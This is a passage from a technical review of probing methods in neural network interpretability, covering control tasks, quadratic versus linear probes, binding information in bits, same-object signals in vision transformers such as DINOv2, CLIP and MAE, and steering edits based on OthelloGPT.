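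For the coloured shapes, the equivalent control would give each of the 256 shape-colour combinations a random label. This works only if the same combinations appear in training and testing, because a probe can't predict a random label for a combination it hasn't seen. Testing on held-out combinations already prevents this kind of memorisation. Controls can target other shortcuts too. In a language model, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed for whether patching in a given internal state would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early positions, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so their performance didn't come from position alone.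 Shuffling labels within each position would also suit photographs in which, say, sky is usually at the top.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to restraining the probe at all. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation $Z$ holds about a property $Y$, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information:

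$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \text{probe loss}.$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a poor probe underestimates the information. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train. Pimentel and colleagues also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

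Pimentel and colleagues pointed out an awkward consequence of their own argument. If every sentence produces different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence, so a perfect probe would measure the sentence and reveal nothing about the model. Researchers want to know how easily they can extract the information, but Pimentel and colleagues left it to others to define what counts as easy.

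Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.5% on a control task, which made the method look unselective and contradicted the paper's other evidence. One explanation is that the representation may already contain what the control task requires, such as the identity of each word, so the score may not be entirely due to the probe. As an alternative to control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues had proposed comparing the representation with a version of itself that lacks some information, such as the context of a word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found the two criteria almost equivalent, according to Belinkov's review of the field, *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Belinkov recommends choosing the probe to suit the question, measuring its complexity if ease of extraction matters and intervening on the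 model if the question is whether the model uses the information.

Later work has tried to determine which simple probes to use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that a probe should have exactly the same structure as the network component that would read the information. In a transformer, that could mean an attention head, which compares tokens by multiplying them. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, noted that two networks can produce identical outputs while their final vectors differ by a rotation, stretch or shift. They looked for families of probes that have a limited number of adjustable weights and can detect the same things after any such change. They proved that only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet both conditions. Linear probes have degree 1 and quadratic probes degree 2, so on this view a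 quadratic probe is the next step up. In language models, on a task that depends on whether two tokens agree, a probe with a single product of weighted sums beat a linear one by 17 to 20 points of AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which chance is 50.

A probe much stronger than that can give misleading results. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) removed all linear information about chemical composition from the vectors of models that process atoms. Linear probes then could not predict average atomic mass, but large ensembles of decision trees predicted it with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95 from the nonlinear traces that remained. Strong probes can also do worse than weak ones. In *From Edges to Depth*, an MLP with 257 times as many parameters as the linear probe had a larger error, probably because it overfitted.

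Stronger probes are most useful when a linear probe fails. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that linear probes on DINOv3 made larger errors at high intensities in a test of physical quantities. An MLP and a small transformer did too, so the linear probe's weakness did not explain the errors. In *Canonical Color*, by contrast, linear probes on Molmo, a vision-language model, recognised objects poorly from the image encoder's output but much better from later layers of the language model. Since those layers receive image information only through the encoder, its output must have contained the information in a form less accessible to a linear probe.

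I don't expect one probe to establish both of the first two claims in the list of four. A strong probe better tests whether the information can be decoded at all, and its failure is more informative than a weak probe's. Testing a claim about the information's form requires a probe that can decode only that form.

### Why an additive probe cannot detect sameness

For judgments of sameness, the strength of the probe matters in a way that a few lines of algebra can show. Li and colleagues included a linear probe that gives two tokens $x$ and $y$ the score

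$$s(x,y) = w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b,$$

and answers "same" if the score is above a threshold. Let $R$ be the token of a red object and $B$ the token of a blue one. Then

$$s(R,B) = w \cdot R + w \cdot B + b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(R,R) + s(B,B)\big].$$

The score of the mixed pair is the average of the scores of the two matching pairs. If both matching scores are above the threshold, their average is too, and the probe wrongly answers "same" for red and blue. More training data can't fix this, because it happens for every choice of weights that puts both matching scores above the threshold.

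Giving the two tokens different weights doesn't solve the problem. In that case

$$s(R,B) + s(B,R) = s(R,R) + s(B,B),$$

so the two mixed pairs have the same average as the two matching pairs, and they cannot both be below a threshold that both matching pairs exceed. The probe can get at most three of the four pairs right.

With the colour scores from the earlier table, 3 for red and −3 for blue, addition gives 6 for two red objects, −6 for two blue ones and 0 for a mixed pair. Multiplication gives 9, 9 and −9, so a quadratic probe easily separates matching pairs from mixed ones. An MLP can too. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) showed that a single hidden layer can compute whether two vectors are equal. For example, two hidden units can compute the positive parts of $a - b$ and $b - a$, which add up to the distance between $a$ and $b$. An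 MLP that succeeds on two separate tokens may therefore have made the comparison itself.

The proof assumes that a red object's token is the same whatever else is in the image. Attention can break this assumption by moving information between objects. If a layer only adds a fixed linear transformation of the right-hand token to the left-hand one, the score is still a sum and the proof still applies. But if a layer multiplies the two colour scores and adds the result to a token along a new direction, the token has 9 in that direction for a match and −9 for a mismatch, and a linear probe can read "same" directly from it. The probe's weights also give a direction along which a researcher can try to edit the judgment.

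*Computation Over Geometry* (2026) found this contrast in a text task, judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Linear probes on separate encodings of the two sentences stayed near chance no matter how many examples they had. More complex comparisons trained on the same encodings needed forty times as many pairs to approach the score of a probe on the model's state after it had processed both sentences together.

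When a linear probe detects sameness in pairs of objects it has not seen, the network has probably already combined information about the two objects. Comparison with an untrained network is still necessary, because random weights also mix tokens nonlinearly.

### Measuring binding in bits

Which colour goes with which shape also depends on combinations, and here too accuracy alone can make a linear probe look better than it is. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the answer as an amount of information.

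Two lists of ones and zeros describe a scene. The feature code $F$ records which features are present anywhere in the image, and the object code $O$ records which objects are present, where an object is a particular combination of features. When a red square and a blue circle swap colours, only the object code changes. If the two scenes are equally likely, knowing the features leaves one bit of uncertainty about the objects, the same as in a fair coin toss. With $n$ equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is $\log_2 n$ bits.

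Binding information is the amount by which a representation $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the object code:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z).$$

Part of this may come from knowing the features, since a scene without any red can't contain a red square. To remove that part, Huang and colleagues also define a version conditional on the features. Because the object code determines the feature code, it is a simple difference:

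$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

A representation that listed the features perfectly, without any indication of how they go together, would score zero on this version.

The main test uses ColorShape, a set of synthetic images whose objects come in 8 colours and 8 shapes, giving 64 possible objects. For each image, Huang and colleagues choose 6 colours and 6 shapes, which allow 36 combinations. They place 18 of these in random positions without overlap, ensuring that every chosen colour and shape appears. The 6 colours can be chosen in 28 ways, and so can the 6 shapes, which gives 784 possible feature codes (choices of colours and shapes). The test set uses 131 feature codes that do not appear in training, so the uncertainty about features is log₂ 131 = 7.0 bits. Each feature code allows 8,058,525,440 sets of 18 objects, so the uncertainty about objects is log₂(131 × 8,058,525,440) =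 39.9 bits.

To estimate how much of this uncertainty remains after seeing DINOv2-Large's summary token, Huang and colleagues train a separate yes-or-no probe for each object: is there a red square, is there a red circle, and so on. Each probe also receives the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. The objects are not independent (there are always 18, for example), and the losses of the separate probes add up to a valid estimate for the whole list only if each one can take the earlier answers into account. For the linear probes, the losses add up to 34.2 bits, so

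$$39.9 - 34.2 = 5.7 \text{ bits}, \qquad 5.7 / 39.9 = 14.3\%.$$

These probes are right about 82% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than always answering "absent", which is right for 46 of the 64 objects (71.9%). A probe that detected every colour and shape in the image but marked every combination of them as present would also be right for 46 objects, the 18 that are there and the 28 whose colour or shape is missing from the image.

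| Probe | Input | Loss (bits) | Binding information (bits) | Share of total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network | Summary token | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention | All patch tokens | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The deep network has about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but recovers only 1.5 bits more, so Huang and colleagues infer that most of the binding information in the summary token is quadratic. To examine its structure, they built a version of the quadratic probe that gives each colour and each shape its own set of weights and multiplies the two. The probes for a red square and a red circle, for example, share the same "red" weights. This version has a sixth of the parameters, and its loss was only 2.4 bits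 higher than the full quadratic probe's. The token therefore seems to encode objects largely as products of a colour part and a shape part.

The 0.8% for the linear probes depends on how feature information is estimated. Conditional binding information subtracts what the token holds about features, and Huang and colleagues estimated that amount with a quadratic probe for all three probes on the summary token. The estimate was 5.4 bits, which leaves 5.7 − 5.4 = 0.3 bits. Using a linear probe's estimate of 2.6 bits instead would leave 3.1 bits, or about 9%. The linear probes would still score far lower, but the "almost nothing" result comes from subtracting a quadratic probe's estimate from a linear probe's.

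Another reason to treat these figures as lower bounds is that the loss also depends on how well a probe uses the earlier answers, which has nothing to do with the token. A predictor that used only how common each object is, without the image or the earlier answers, would have a loss of about 55 bits, well above the 39.9 bits of real uncertainty. When Huang and colleagues withheld the earlier answers from the quadratic probes, the loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits. Some of the gap between the linear and quadratic probes may therefore exist because the quadratic probes use the earlier answers better.

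### What the patch tokens keep

The summary token appears to lose about half of the binding information, so Huang and colleagues checked whether the patch tokens still had it. Joining all the patch tokens together would make the probe enormous. Instead, each object's probe learns a query vector $q$, compares it with every patch token $s_i$ and takes a weighted average:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot s_j}}, \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_i a_i s_i.$$

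A quadratic probe then takes the average $\bar{s}$ as input and recovers 92.2% of the binding information. When the object is in the image, the highest-weighted patch almost always belongs to it.

That pattern helps explain the result and limits what we can conclude from it. The objects don't overlap, so a patch token in the middle of a red square can encode "red" and "square" without interference from the blue circle elsewhere. The features stay together because they share a location, and the probe has learned which locations to use. The untrained network would be a useful comparison because it also keeps separate places in separate tokens. The summary token's lower score is more informative, since the network has to combine 18 objects in a single vector.

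Huang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the images, this time using the summary token together with the average of the patch tokens. CLIP's share of binding information fell as the number of colours and shapes rose from 1 to 7 each, though much more slowly than the number of possible scenes grew. To test occlusion, they used CLEVR (a set of computer-generated scenes of solid objects) and lowered the camera so that the objects hid more of one another. DINOv2-Large's share beyond features fell steadily from 58.7% at the highest camera position to 45.0% at the lowest.

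They used photographs from Visual Genome, which has detailed labels for objects and their attributes. They kept about 50,000 images and the 20 most common object types, which they paired with either 20 colours or the 20 most common attributes of any kind. The figures below are again shares beyond features.

| Model | ColorShape (7 colours, 7 shapes) | CLEVR | Visual Genome, colours | Visual Genome, common attributes |
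|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP Large, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP Large, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

Raising CLIP's input resolution improved its score on every dataset. Neither CLIP nor DINOv2 is consistently better, although DINOv2 has the stronger same-object signal in Li and colleagues' pairwise probes. Scores on photographs are similar to those on synthetic images but rest on a weaker estimate of the uncertainty. Nobody controls which objects appear together in photographs, so Huang and colleagues assumed that objects occur independently, but in real scenes green grass often appears with green trees. A probe that receives earlier answers can use such regularities, and the calculation may then attribute information from those answers to the tokens.

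The method also needs a fixed vocabulary of separate features, which suits colour names better than continuous properties such as size. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure decodable information, which the model may not use. This matters most for the 92.2% result, because finding that information required a probe with a trained query for each object, and the components that read DINOv2's patch tokens may have no equivalent to those queries.

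## Testing whether two patches belong to the same object

A network could keep each object's colour and shape together by location alone, without representing which locations belong to the same object. Li and colleagues looked for this same-object signal by training probes on pairs of patch tokens from the same photograph.

The photographs come from ADE20K, a dataset in which annotators have outlined the objects. The researchers drew 64 patches from each photograph, which gives about 2,000 pairs per photograph, and labelled a pair "same" if both patches lay on one object. The baseline is 72.6%, the score for always answering "different".

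### Ways to compare two tokens

The order of the two patches should not affect the answer, so every probe is symmetric in their tokens, $x$ and $y$. The linear probe is $\sigma(w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b)$.

The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies the tokens entry by entry and gives each product its own weight:

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i y_i + b\Big).$$

The full quadratic probe learns a small number of directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$. It computes both tokens' scores along each direction, multiplies the two scores, and adds or subtracts the product:

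$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j\,(u_j \cdot x)(u_j \cdot y) + b\Big), \qquad s_j = \pm 1.$$

Li and colleagues write the same sum as $x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y$, where the directions are the rows of $W_1$, and $W_2$ is a copy of $W_1$ with the signs of some rows flipped. Suppose there are two directions, both with positive signs. One token scores 2 and 1 along them, and the other scores 3 and −1. The products are 6 and −1, which add up to 5. Adding $b = -2$ gives 3, which the probe converts to a 95% probability that the patches belong to the same object.

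Two further probes are "pointwise", meaning that they classify each patch separately and then compare the classifications:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b), \quad q = \mathrm{softmax}(Wy + b), \quad \text{score} = \sum_c p_c\, q_c.$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If one patch is 90% likely to be a car and 10% likely to be a boat, and the other is 80% likely to be a car and 20% likely to be a boat, the pair's score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Patches from two different cars could easily get the same score. The other pointwise probe therefore predicts the identity of the object instead of its class. This probe is harder to train because "object 1" in one photograph is unrelated to "object 1" in another, so training has to match the probe's outputs to the objects separately for each photograph.

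In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe beat all the others from the middle layers onward. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal is quadratic, is spread over many dimensions, and contains more than the object's class. The linear probe's poor result is weak evidence that the signal is quadratic, because no additive probe can compare separately encoded tokens. Only the comparison needs to be quadratic. Each token's contribution, $u_j \cdot x$, is a weighted sum, so the network may store a linear code for the object in each token.

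The researchers assume that a token is the sum of a feature part and a binding part, and they use the probe's directions to extract the binding part. The probe's comparison of two patches has the same form as the product of queries and keys in attention, so later layers could in principle make it too.

The term "linear probe" has several meanings in this literature. Singal uses it for a weighted sum of the products $x_i y_i$, which is the diagonal quadratic probe above, and so can describe the same-object signal as linearly decodable even though Li and colleagues' linear probe does badly. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), a linear probe takes a single token and predicts whether its patch lies on the main object or the background. An additive probe can do this because the task doesn't require comparing tokens.

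### Accuracy by model and layer

The table gives the quadratic probe's accuracy at the best layer of each model. A depth of 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain over baseline (points) | Share of baseline errors removed | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 64% | 0.78 |
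| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ImageNet (Large) | 84.2% | 11.6 | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP (Large) | 82.9% | 10.3 | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE (Large) | 76.3% | 3.7 | 14% | 0.13 |

The baseline is wrong on 27.4% of pairs and the DINOv2-Large probe on 9.8%, so the probe makes 64% fewer errors. The smallest DINOv2 beats all three Large models with other training, so model size does not explain the ranking. Li and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learns about objects because it has to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same scene, while CLIP learns from captions that name objects and supervised models learn from class labels. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't test them because the models also differ in their training images.

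The encoding changes gradually between layers. In DINOv2-Large, the probe scored 89.0% at layer 15 and 90.1% at layer 18. A probe that compared one patch's layer 15 token with another patch's layer 18 token still scored 83.3%.

The information in the signal may also change from layer to layer. In the test image with two identical red cars, the early layers of DINOv2-Large grouped patches by surface appearance, the middle layers separated the individual cars, and the later layers grouped all the red cars together. In a simpler image with only the two identical cars and a boat, the probe's scores for pairs with one patch on each car were correctly near 0 before layer 12. The scores then rose, and many were near 1 by the last layer.

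The probe's accuracy on photographs peaks at layer 18, where the identical cars have already begun to merge. Photographs rarely contain identical objects, so a probe probably loses little accuracy by merging them and gains more from distinguishing different kinds of object, such as a car and a tree. The layer with the highest accuracy may therefore not be the best at separating individual objects.

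Li and colleagues link the merging to a loss of positional information. They trained linear probes to predict each patch's coordinates, and the probes' error rose markedly at layer 21. Position is the only thing that distinguishes identical patches at the input, and DINO's training encourages outputs that do not depend on where a crop came from.

Li and colleagues also used four identical cars, A to D, each cut into patches in the same way. They subtracted each token of car A from the corresponding tokens of cars B, C and D. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars, along just three directions. They interpret this as a compact code for individual objects. But every patch of car B is the same distance and direction from its counterpart on car A, so tokens that encoded only position could also produce these clusters. Li and colleagues count such positional differences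 as part of the binding signal, so the experiment can't separate information about which object a patch belongs to from information about where the patch is.

### A ranking that changed between versions

The paper's two versions rank supervised models and MAE in opposite orders. The first version's abstract (28 October 2025) says the signal emerges reliably in DINO, MAE and CLIP but is markedly weaker in supervised ImageNet models. The later version's abstract (21 January 2026) says it emerges reliably in DINO, CLIP and supervised models but is markedly weaker in MAE. The published conference paper has the later ranking and the accuracies in the table above.

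The submission record gives no reason for the reversal. The conference paper still has a heading about binding in "self-supervised ViTs", although its supervised model scores higher than CLIP and MAE. Both versions support the claim that a transformer architecture alone does not guarantee a strong signal. But the first version suggested that the signal is weak after training with class labels, while the second suggests that it is weak after training to reconstruct pixels.

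Singal's results match the later ranking. On COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, the same-object probe scored an AUC of 0.54 for MAE and 0.85 for CLIP, where chance is 0.5. This test used one layer and one probe per model.

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, found the opposite order for MAE and supervised models. They placed two dots on each of 255 COCO photographs and asked people whether the dots were on the same object. Each photograph appeared in four versions, with the dots close together or far apart and on the same object or on different ones. The distances were matched, so people could not answer from distance alone. They answered correctly 90% of the time.

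The researchers then trained a small MLP on the two patch tokens under the dots, taken from each model's last layer, using about 30,000 pairs from other photographs. On the 1,020 test pairs, it scored 91.9% with DINOv3, 89.0% with DINOv2, 80.7% with MAE and 76.5% with the original DINO. With the two supervised transformers, it scored 70.6% and 72.2%. All the models were Base size.

Related tests also favour masked training. Across the 25 models in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, masked-image models were generally the best at separating the main object from its background and supervised models were generally the worst. However, the masked-image group includes models that also learned from CLIP features or text. A separate group, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), found in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* that MAE and CLIP outperformed supervised models on a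 test of sensitivity to global structure. Fine-tuning the models to classify images made them considerably worse at this test. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* that MAE models fill in missing parts of an image in ways that continue its contours and preserve its overall form.

Several differences in method could contribute to the disagreement. Adeli and colleagues used the last layer, whereas the supervised model in the table peaks at a depth of 0.39. Its later layers may discard grouping information as they compute the image's category. The more recent ranking also comes from images resized to give every model 1,369 patches. Standard MAE training uses 196 patches, with 49 visible, so the test conditions differ greatly from those in training. But supervised models commonly train on 196 patches too, so the resizing can't fully explain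 the disagreement unless MAE is more sensitive to it.

The form of the probe doesn't resolve the disagreement either. With a quadratic probe, MAE scores 99.0% on pairs of identical blobs, the highest of the seven models in *I Walk the Line*. Such a probe can therefore read grouping from MAE's representations, at least in simple images. On photographs, DINOv2 or DINOv3 consistently ranks first, but the order of MAE and supervised models depends on the test.

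Adeli and colleagues also provide more direct evidence that training matters. They fine-tuned supervised models to classify images while matching DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches. This raised accuracy on the dot task by roughly 8 to 18 points without changing the models' architecture.

### Distance and class

An accuracy of 90% does not reveal what information the probe uses. Singal measured how the probe's answer depends on the distance between two patches of the same object. If the tokens held a perfect code for each object, distance would make no difference. Instead, the average probability that the probe gave to "same" fell with distance and then levelled off:

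$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

Here $d$ is the distance in patches, $c$ is the floor, $a$ is the amount by which the curve starts above the floor, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it falls. For DINOv3 on COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43. The average probability was 0.69 for the nearest pairs. If those pairs are about 1.5 patches apart, $a$ is about 0.34. For two patches of one object that are 8 patches apart, the formula then gives

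$$0.34 \times e^{-8/5.5} + 0.43 \approx 0.08 + 0.43 = 0.51.$$

Beyond 15 patches, the measured probability was 0.44, almost at the floor.

The decay also explains most of the difference in accuracy between small and large objects, because large objects contain more distant pairs. On same-object pairs from ADE20K, accuracy was 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches and 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. When Singal compared pairs at similar distances in DINOv3, size mattered much less. Pairs less than 3 patches apart averaged 0.74 in all four size groups. At 10 to 15 patches, the average was 0.59 for the smallest objects and 0.54 for the largest.

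The decay appeared with all three types of probe that Singal tried, though its size varied. In DINOv3, the probability fell by 0.19 from near to far pairs with a full quadratic probe and by 0.44 with an MLP. These results therefore support the existence of the decay more strongly than any particular range.

Singal calls the decay "close to expected", because neighbouring patches tend to have similar features and any probe that relies on similarity will favour them. The paper puts more weight on the floor and on evidence that it reflects class.

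However, the floor is hard to interpret by itself. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probe with no information would give every pair a probability of 0.5. A floor of 0.43 means that the probe slightly favours "different" for distant patches of one object. This could still be a useful signal if distant patches of different objects score lower, but the curve includes only same-object pairs.

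When two patches were on different objects, the probe correctly answered "different" less often if the objects belonged to the same class, such as two chairs, than if they belonged to different classes. The largest gap at any layer was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap was still 12.6 points after Singal matched the pairs for distance and 13.1 after matching them for object size. On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 for objects smaller than 24 patches.

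Singal compared this with a simpler classifier based on cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two tokens point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The classifier answers "same" when the similarity exceeds a threshold. Its gap for objects of the same class was only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal concludes that the trained probe reads a binding relation that the overall similarity of the tokens does not capture.

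The comparison shows that the probe does more than measure overall similarity, but the extra information could be about class. Unlike cosine similarity, the probe has learned weights, so it can give more weight to directions that distinguish chairs from tables. Since patches from different classes always belong to different objects, training rewards the probe for using those directions. Such a probe would produce a larger gap between same-class and different-class pairs even if the tokens had no separate code for individual objects.

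It is also unclear how the role of class changes with depth. In the image with identical cars, DINOv2 increasingly grouped objects by class towards its last layer. Across Singal's photographs, however, DINOv2's same-class gap was largest halfway through the network, at 13.5 points, and fell to 4.0 at the last layer. The floor was 0.53 about a quarter of the way through and near zero at the end. It isn't clear which pattern is typical, because the car result comes from a few constructed images, and Singal tested only four layers and describes the pattern as preliminary.

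A decay with distance is also compatible with a representation of objects. In the experiment by Adeli and colleagues, people took longer to judge that two dots were on the same object when the dots were farther apart, but distance had little effect when the dots were on different objects. An MLP trained on DINOv3's tokens to predict the reaction times reproduced both patterns. People can evidently recognise a large object as one thing even though they take longer to connect its distant parts.

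### Continuous outlines

Two patches may also seem to belong together because an outline runs smoothly from one to the other. Psychologists call this continuity, one of the Gestalt principles by which people group what they see. Tartaglini and Lepori tested it in *I Walk the Line* with images of two identical blobs placed 5 to 12 pixels apart, so the probe could not use class or appearance to determine which blob a patch belonged to.

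They trained a quadratic probe on intact blobs and then tested it on two scrambled versions. In one, they rotated each patch in place by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which broke the blob's outline. In the other, they shuffled the positions of the patches within each blob. The table compares accuracy on intact blobs with the higher of the two scrambled scores. Chance is about 50%.

| Model | Intact blobs | Scrambled blobs | Difference (points) |
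|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, 16-pixel patches | 99.0% | 87.3% | 11.7 |
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 98.7% | 87.2% | 11.5 |
| Supervised, 16-pixel patches | 95.5% | 84.7% | 10.8 |
| Supervised, 32-pixel patches | 95.5% | 83.6% | 11.9 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3% | 81.3% | 10.0 |
| DINO, 16-pixel patches | 91.2% | 85.1% | 6.1 |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 90.4% | 82.8% | 7.6 |

With open curves instead of blobs, the differences ranged from 9.4 to 16.6 points. Continuity therefore seems to help, but the probe stays far above chance without it, probably because patches of one blob are still close together. Some of the drop may also occur because the probe was trained on intact blobs rather than scrambled ones.

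Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that follow outlines. They took an image of a single blob and slid one patch on its edge out of alignment in small steps. At each step $t$, they measured how much attention the neighbouring edge patches gave to the moving patch. As a control, they repeated this with the moving patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, so that it had the same pixels but no longer continued the outline. The continuity score is

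$$S(t) = \max\left(1,\ \frac{\text{attention to the unrotated patch}}{\text{attention to the rotated patch}}\right).$$

A score of 8 means the neighbours give the patch eight times as much attention when it has its original orientation. In the heads with the highest scores, the score peaked when the patch was perfectly aligned and fell as the patch moved out of alignment. Most of these heads were in the first four layers. The same heads tended to score highly for blobs, curves and photographs of real objects, with an average correlation of 0.66 between datasets. In untrained networks, no head beyond the first layer showed any preference for continuity.

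To test whether these heads contribute to the same-object signal, the researchers ablated five of them at a time. For each layer they probed, they chose the five heads with the highest continuity scores in the preceding layers and replaced each head's output with its average. They then measured how much the probe's accuracy fell on intact and scrambled images:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{drop on intact images} - \text{drop on scrambled images}.$$

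For example, if the ablation lowered performance by 8 points on intact blobs and 3 on scrambled ones, selectivity would be 5 points. A positive value suggests that the heads carry information about continuity in particular, because general damage to the network should affect both kinds of image.

For each layer, Tartaglini and Lepori also ablated 20 random sets of five heads, with the same number of heads from each layer as in the chosen set. The continuity heads were typically more selective than the random sets in at least one layer of each model. This is a modest result, since a model with twelve layers gives several chances to find such a layer. Tartaglini and Lepori consider the results positive but somewhat preliminary, and note that some of the random sets probably included other continuity heads.

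The ablation changes the network's internal state, but its effect is measured with the probe rather than the network's own output. The result is evidence that the heads help produce the information the probe reads, but not that the network uses this information to classify an image or reconstruct a missing patch. Testing that requires changing the signal and measuring the network's own performance, as Li and colleagues did when they scrambled the signal across patches.

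### Object identity, closeness or class

Class similarity alone can't explain the results. Although the two blobs are identical, the best probes correctly classify almost every pair of patches as belonging to the same object or to different ones. On photographs, the quadratic probe also beats the pointwise probe that compares classes. In Li and colleagues' example of overlapping deer, the quadratic probe separates the animals and links the disconnected visible parts of one of them. A single example is weak evidence, but neither class similarity nor closeness would produce that result.

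The distance between patches doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy. In the dot experiment, same-object and different-object pairs were equally far apart, and an MLP still scored about 90% with DINOv2 and DINOv3. Rotating the patches of a blob in place also lowered accuracy. But the probes could be using class in the photographs and continuity in the blobs, so these results don't establish a general code for individual objects.

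The probe connects neighbouring patches more reliably than the two ends of a bus, and it separates a chair from a table more reliably than it separates two chairs. If the tokens contained a clean code for each object, neither difference should appear. The tokens could still contain a noisy object code alongside information about class and position. The separation of identical cars in the middle layers is consistent with such a code, but the cars' different positions are enough to tell them apart.

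A same-object probe most likely relies on a mixture of class, position and grouping, in proportions that depend on the model, the layer and the images. A stricter test would compare pairs of patches from one object with pairs split across two lookalike objects, matching the pairs for both distance and local appearance. Until researchers separate these sources, the directions the probe learns may carry class and position as well as grouping, so an edit along them could change the network's output even if the network has no separate representation of which patches form an object.

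## Adding a probe's direction to change a judgment

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of tokens, and the simplest intervention adds that direction to the tokens during a run:

$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

Here $h$ is a token, $d$ is a row of the probe's weights and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. A probe for whether two objects match has one row for "same" and one for "different", and it predicts the label whose row gives the larger weighted sum. To turn "same" into "different", the researcher adds the "different" row, scaled by $\alpha$, to the token and runs the remaining layers on the result.

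The edit always raises that row's weighted sum, because $d \cdot h' = d \cdot h + \alpha\, d \cdot d$ and $d \cdot d$ is positive. Therefore, only a change in the network's output, not in the probe's reading, is evidence about the network.

The researcher should edit a layer after the network has computed the judgment but before later layers have finished using it, and usually edits the tokens of the objects concerned. If $\alpha$ is too small, the answer doesn't change, and if it is too large, the tokens end up in states that no image produces. The experiment also needs a control edit of similar size that should not change the answer.

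It is less obvious which vector to take from the probe. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the probe's two weight rows, so rows of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give the same predictions as rows of (1, 5) and (−1, 5). But adding (−1, 0) is a very different edit from adding (−1, 5). A penalty on large weights shrinks the part the two rows share, and subtracting one row from the other removes it.

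### Editing the board in a game of Othello

Lepori and colleagues took the method from work on OthelloGPT, a model that plays Othello. In this board game, two players place black and white discs and capture lines of each other's discs. The model receives only a list of moves and learns to predict which moves are legal next. *Emergent World Representations*, a 2022 paper, found that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's internal vectors but that linear probes did poorly.

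Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the probe's labels from colour to ownership. A linear probe for black, white or empty squares never exceeded 75% accuracy, but one for "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, reached 99.6%. Black discs are "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns, so colour depends on a combination of ownership and turn. This combination is hard to compute with a weighted sum, for the same reason that sameness is.

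Nanda and colleagues added a square's "mine" direction at every layer to turn the opponent's disc there into the current player's. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc with the "empty" direction reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

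Whether a model uses its board representation seems to depend on the model's depth. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello model. But Millière and Buckner, reviewing this work in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), write that shallow models do not use the board representation causally.

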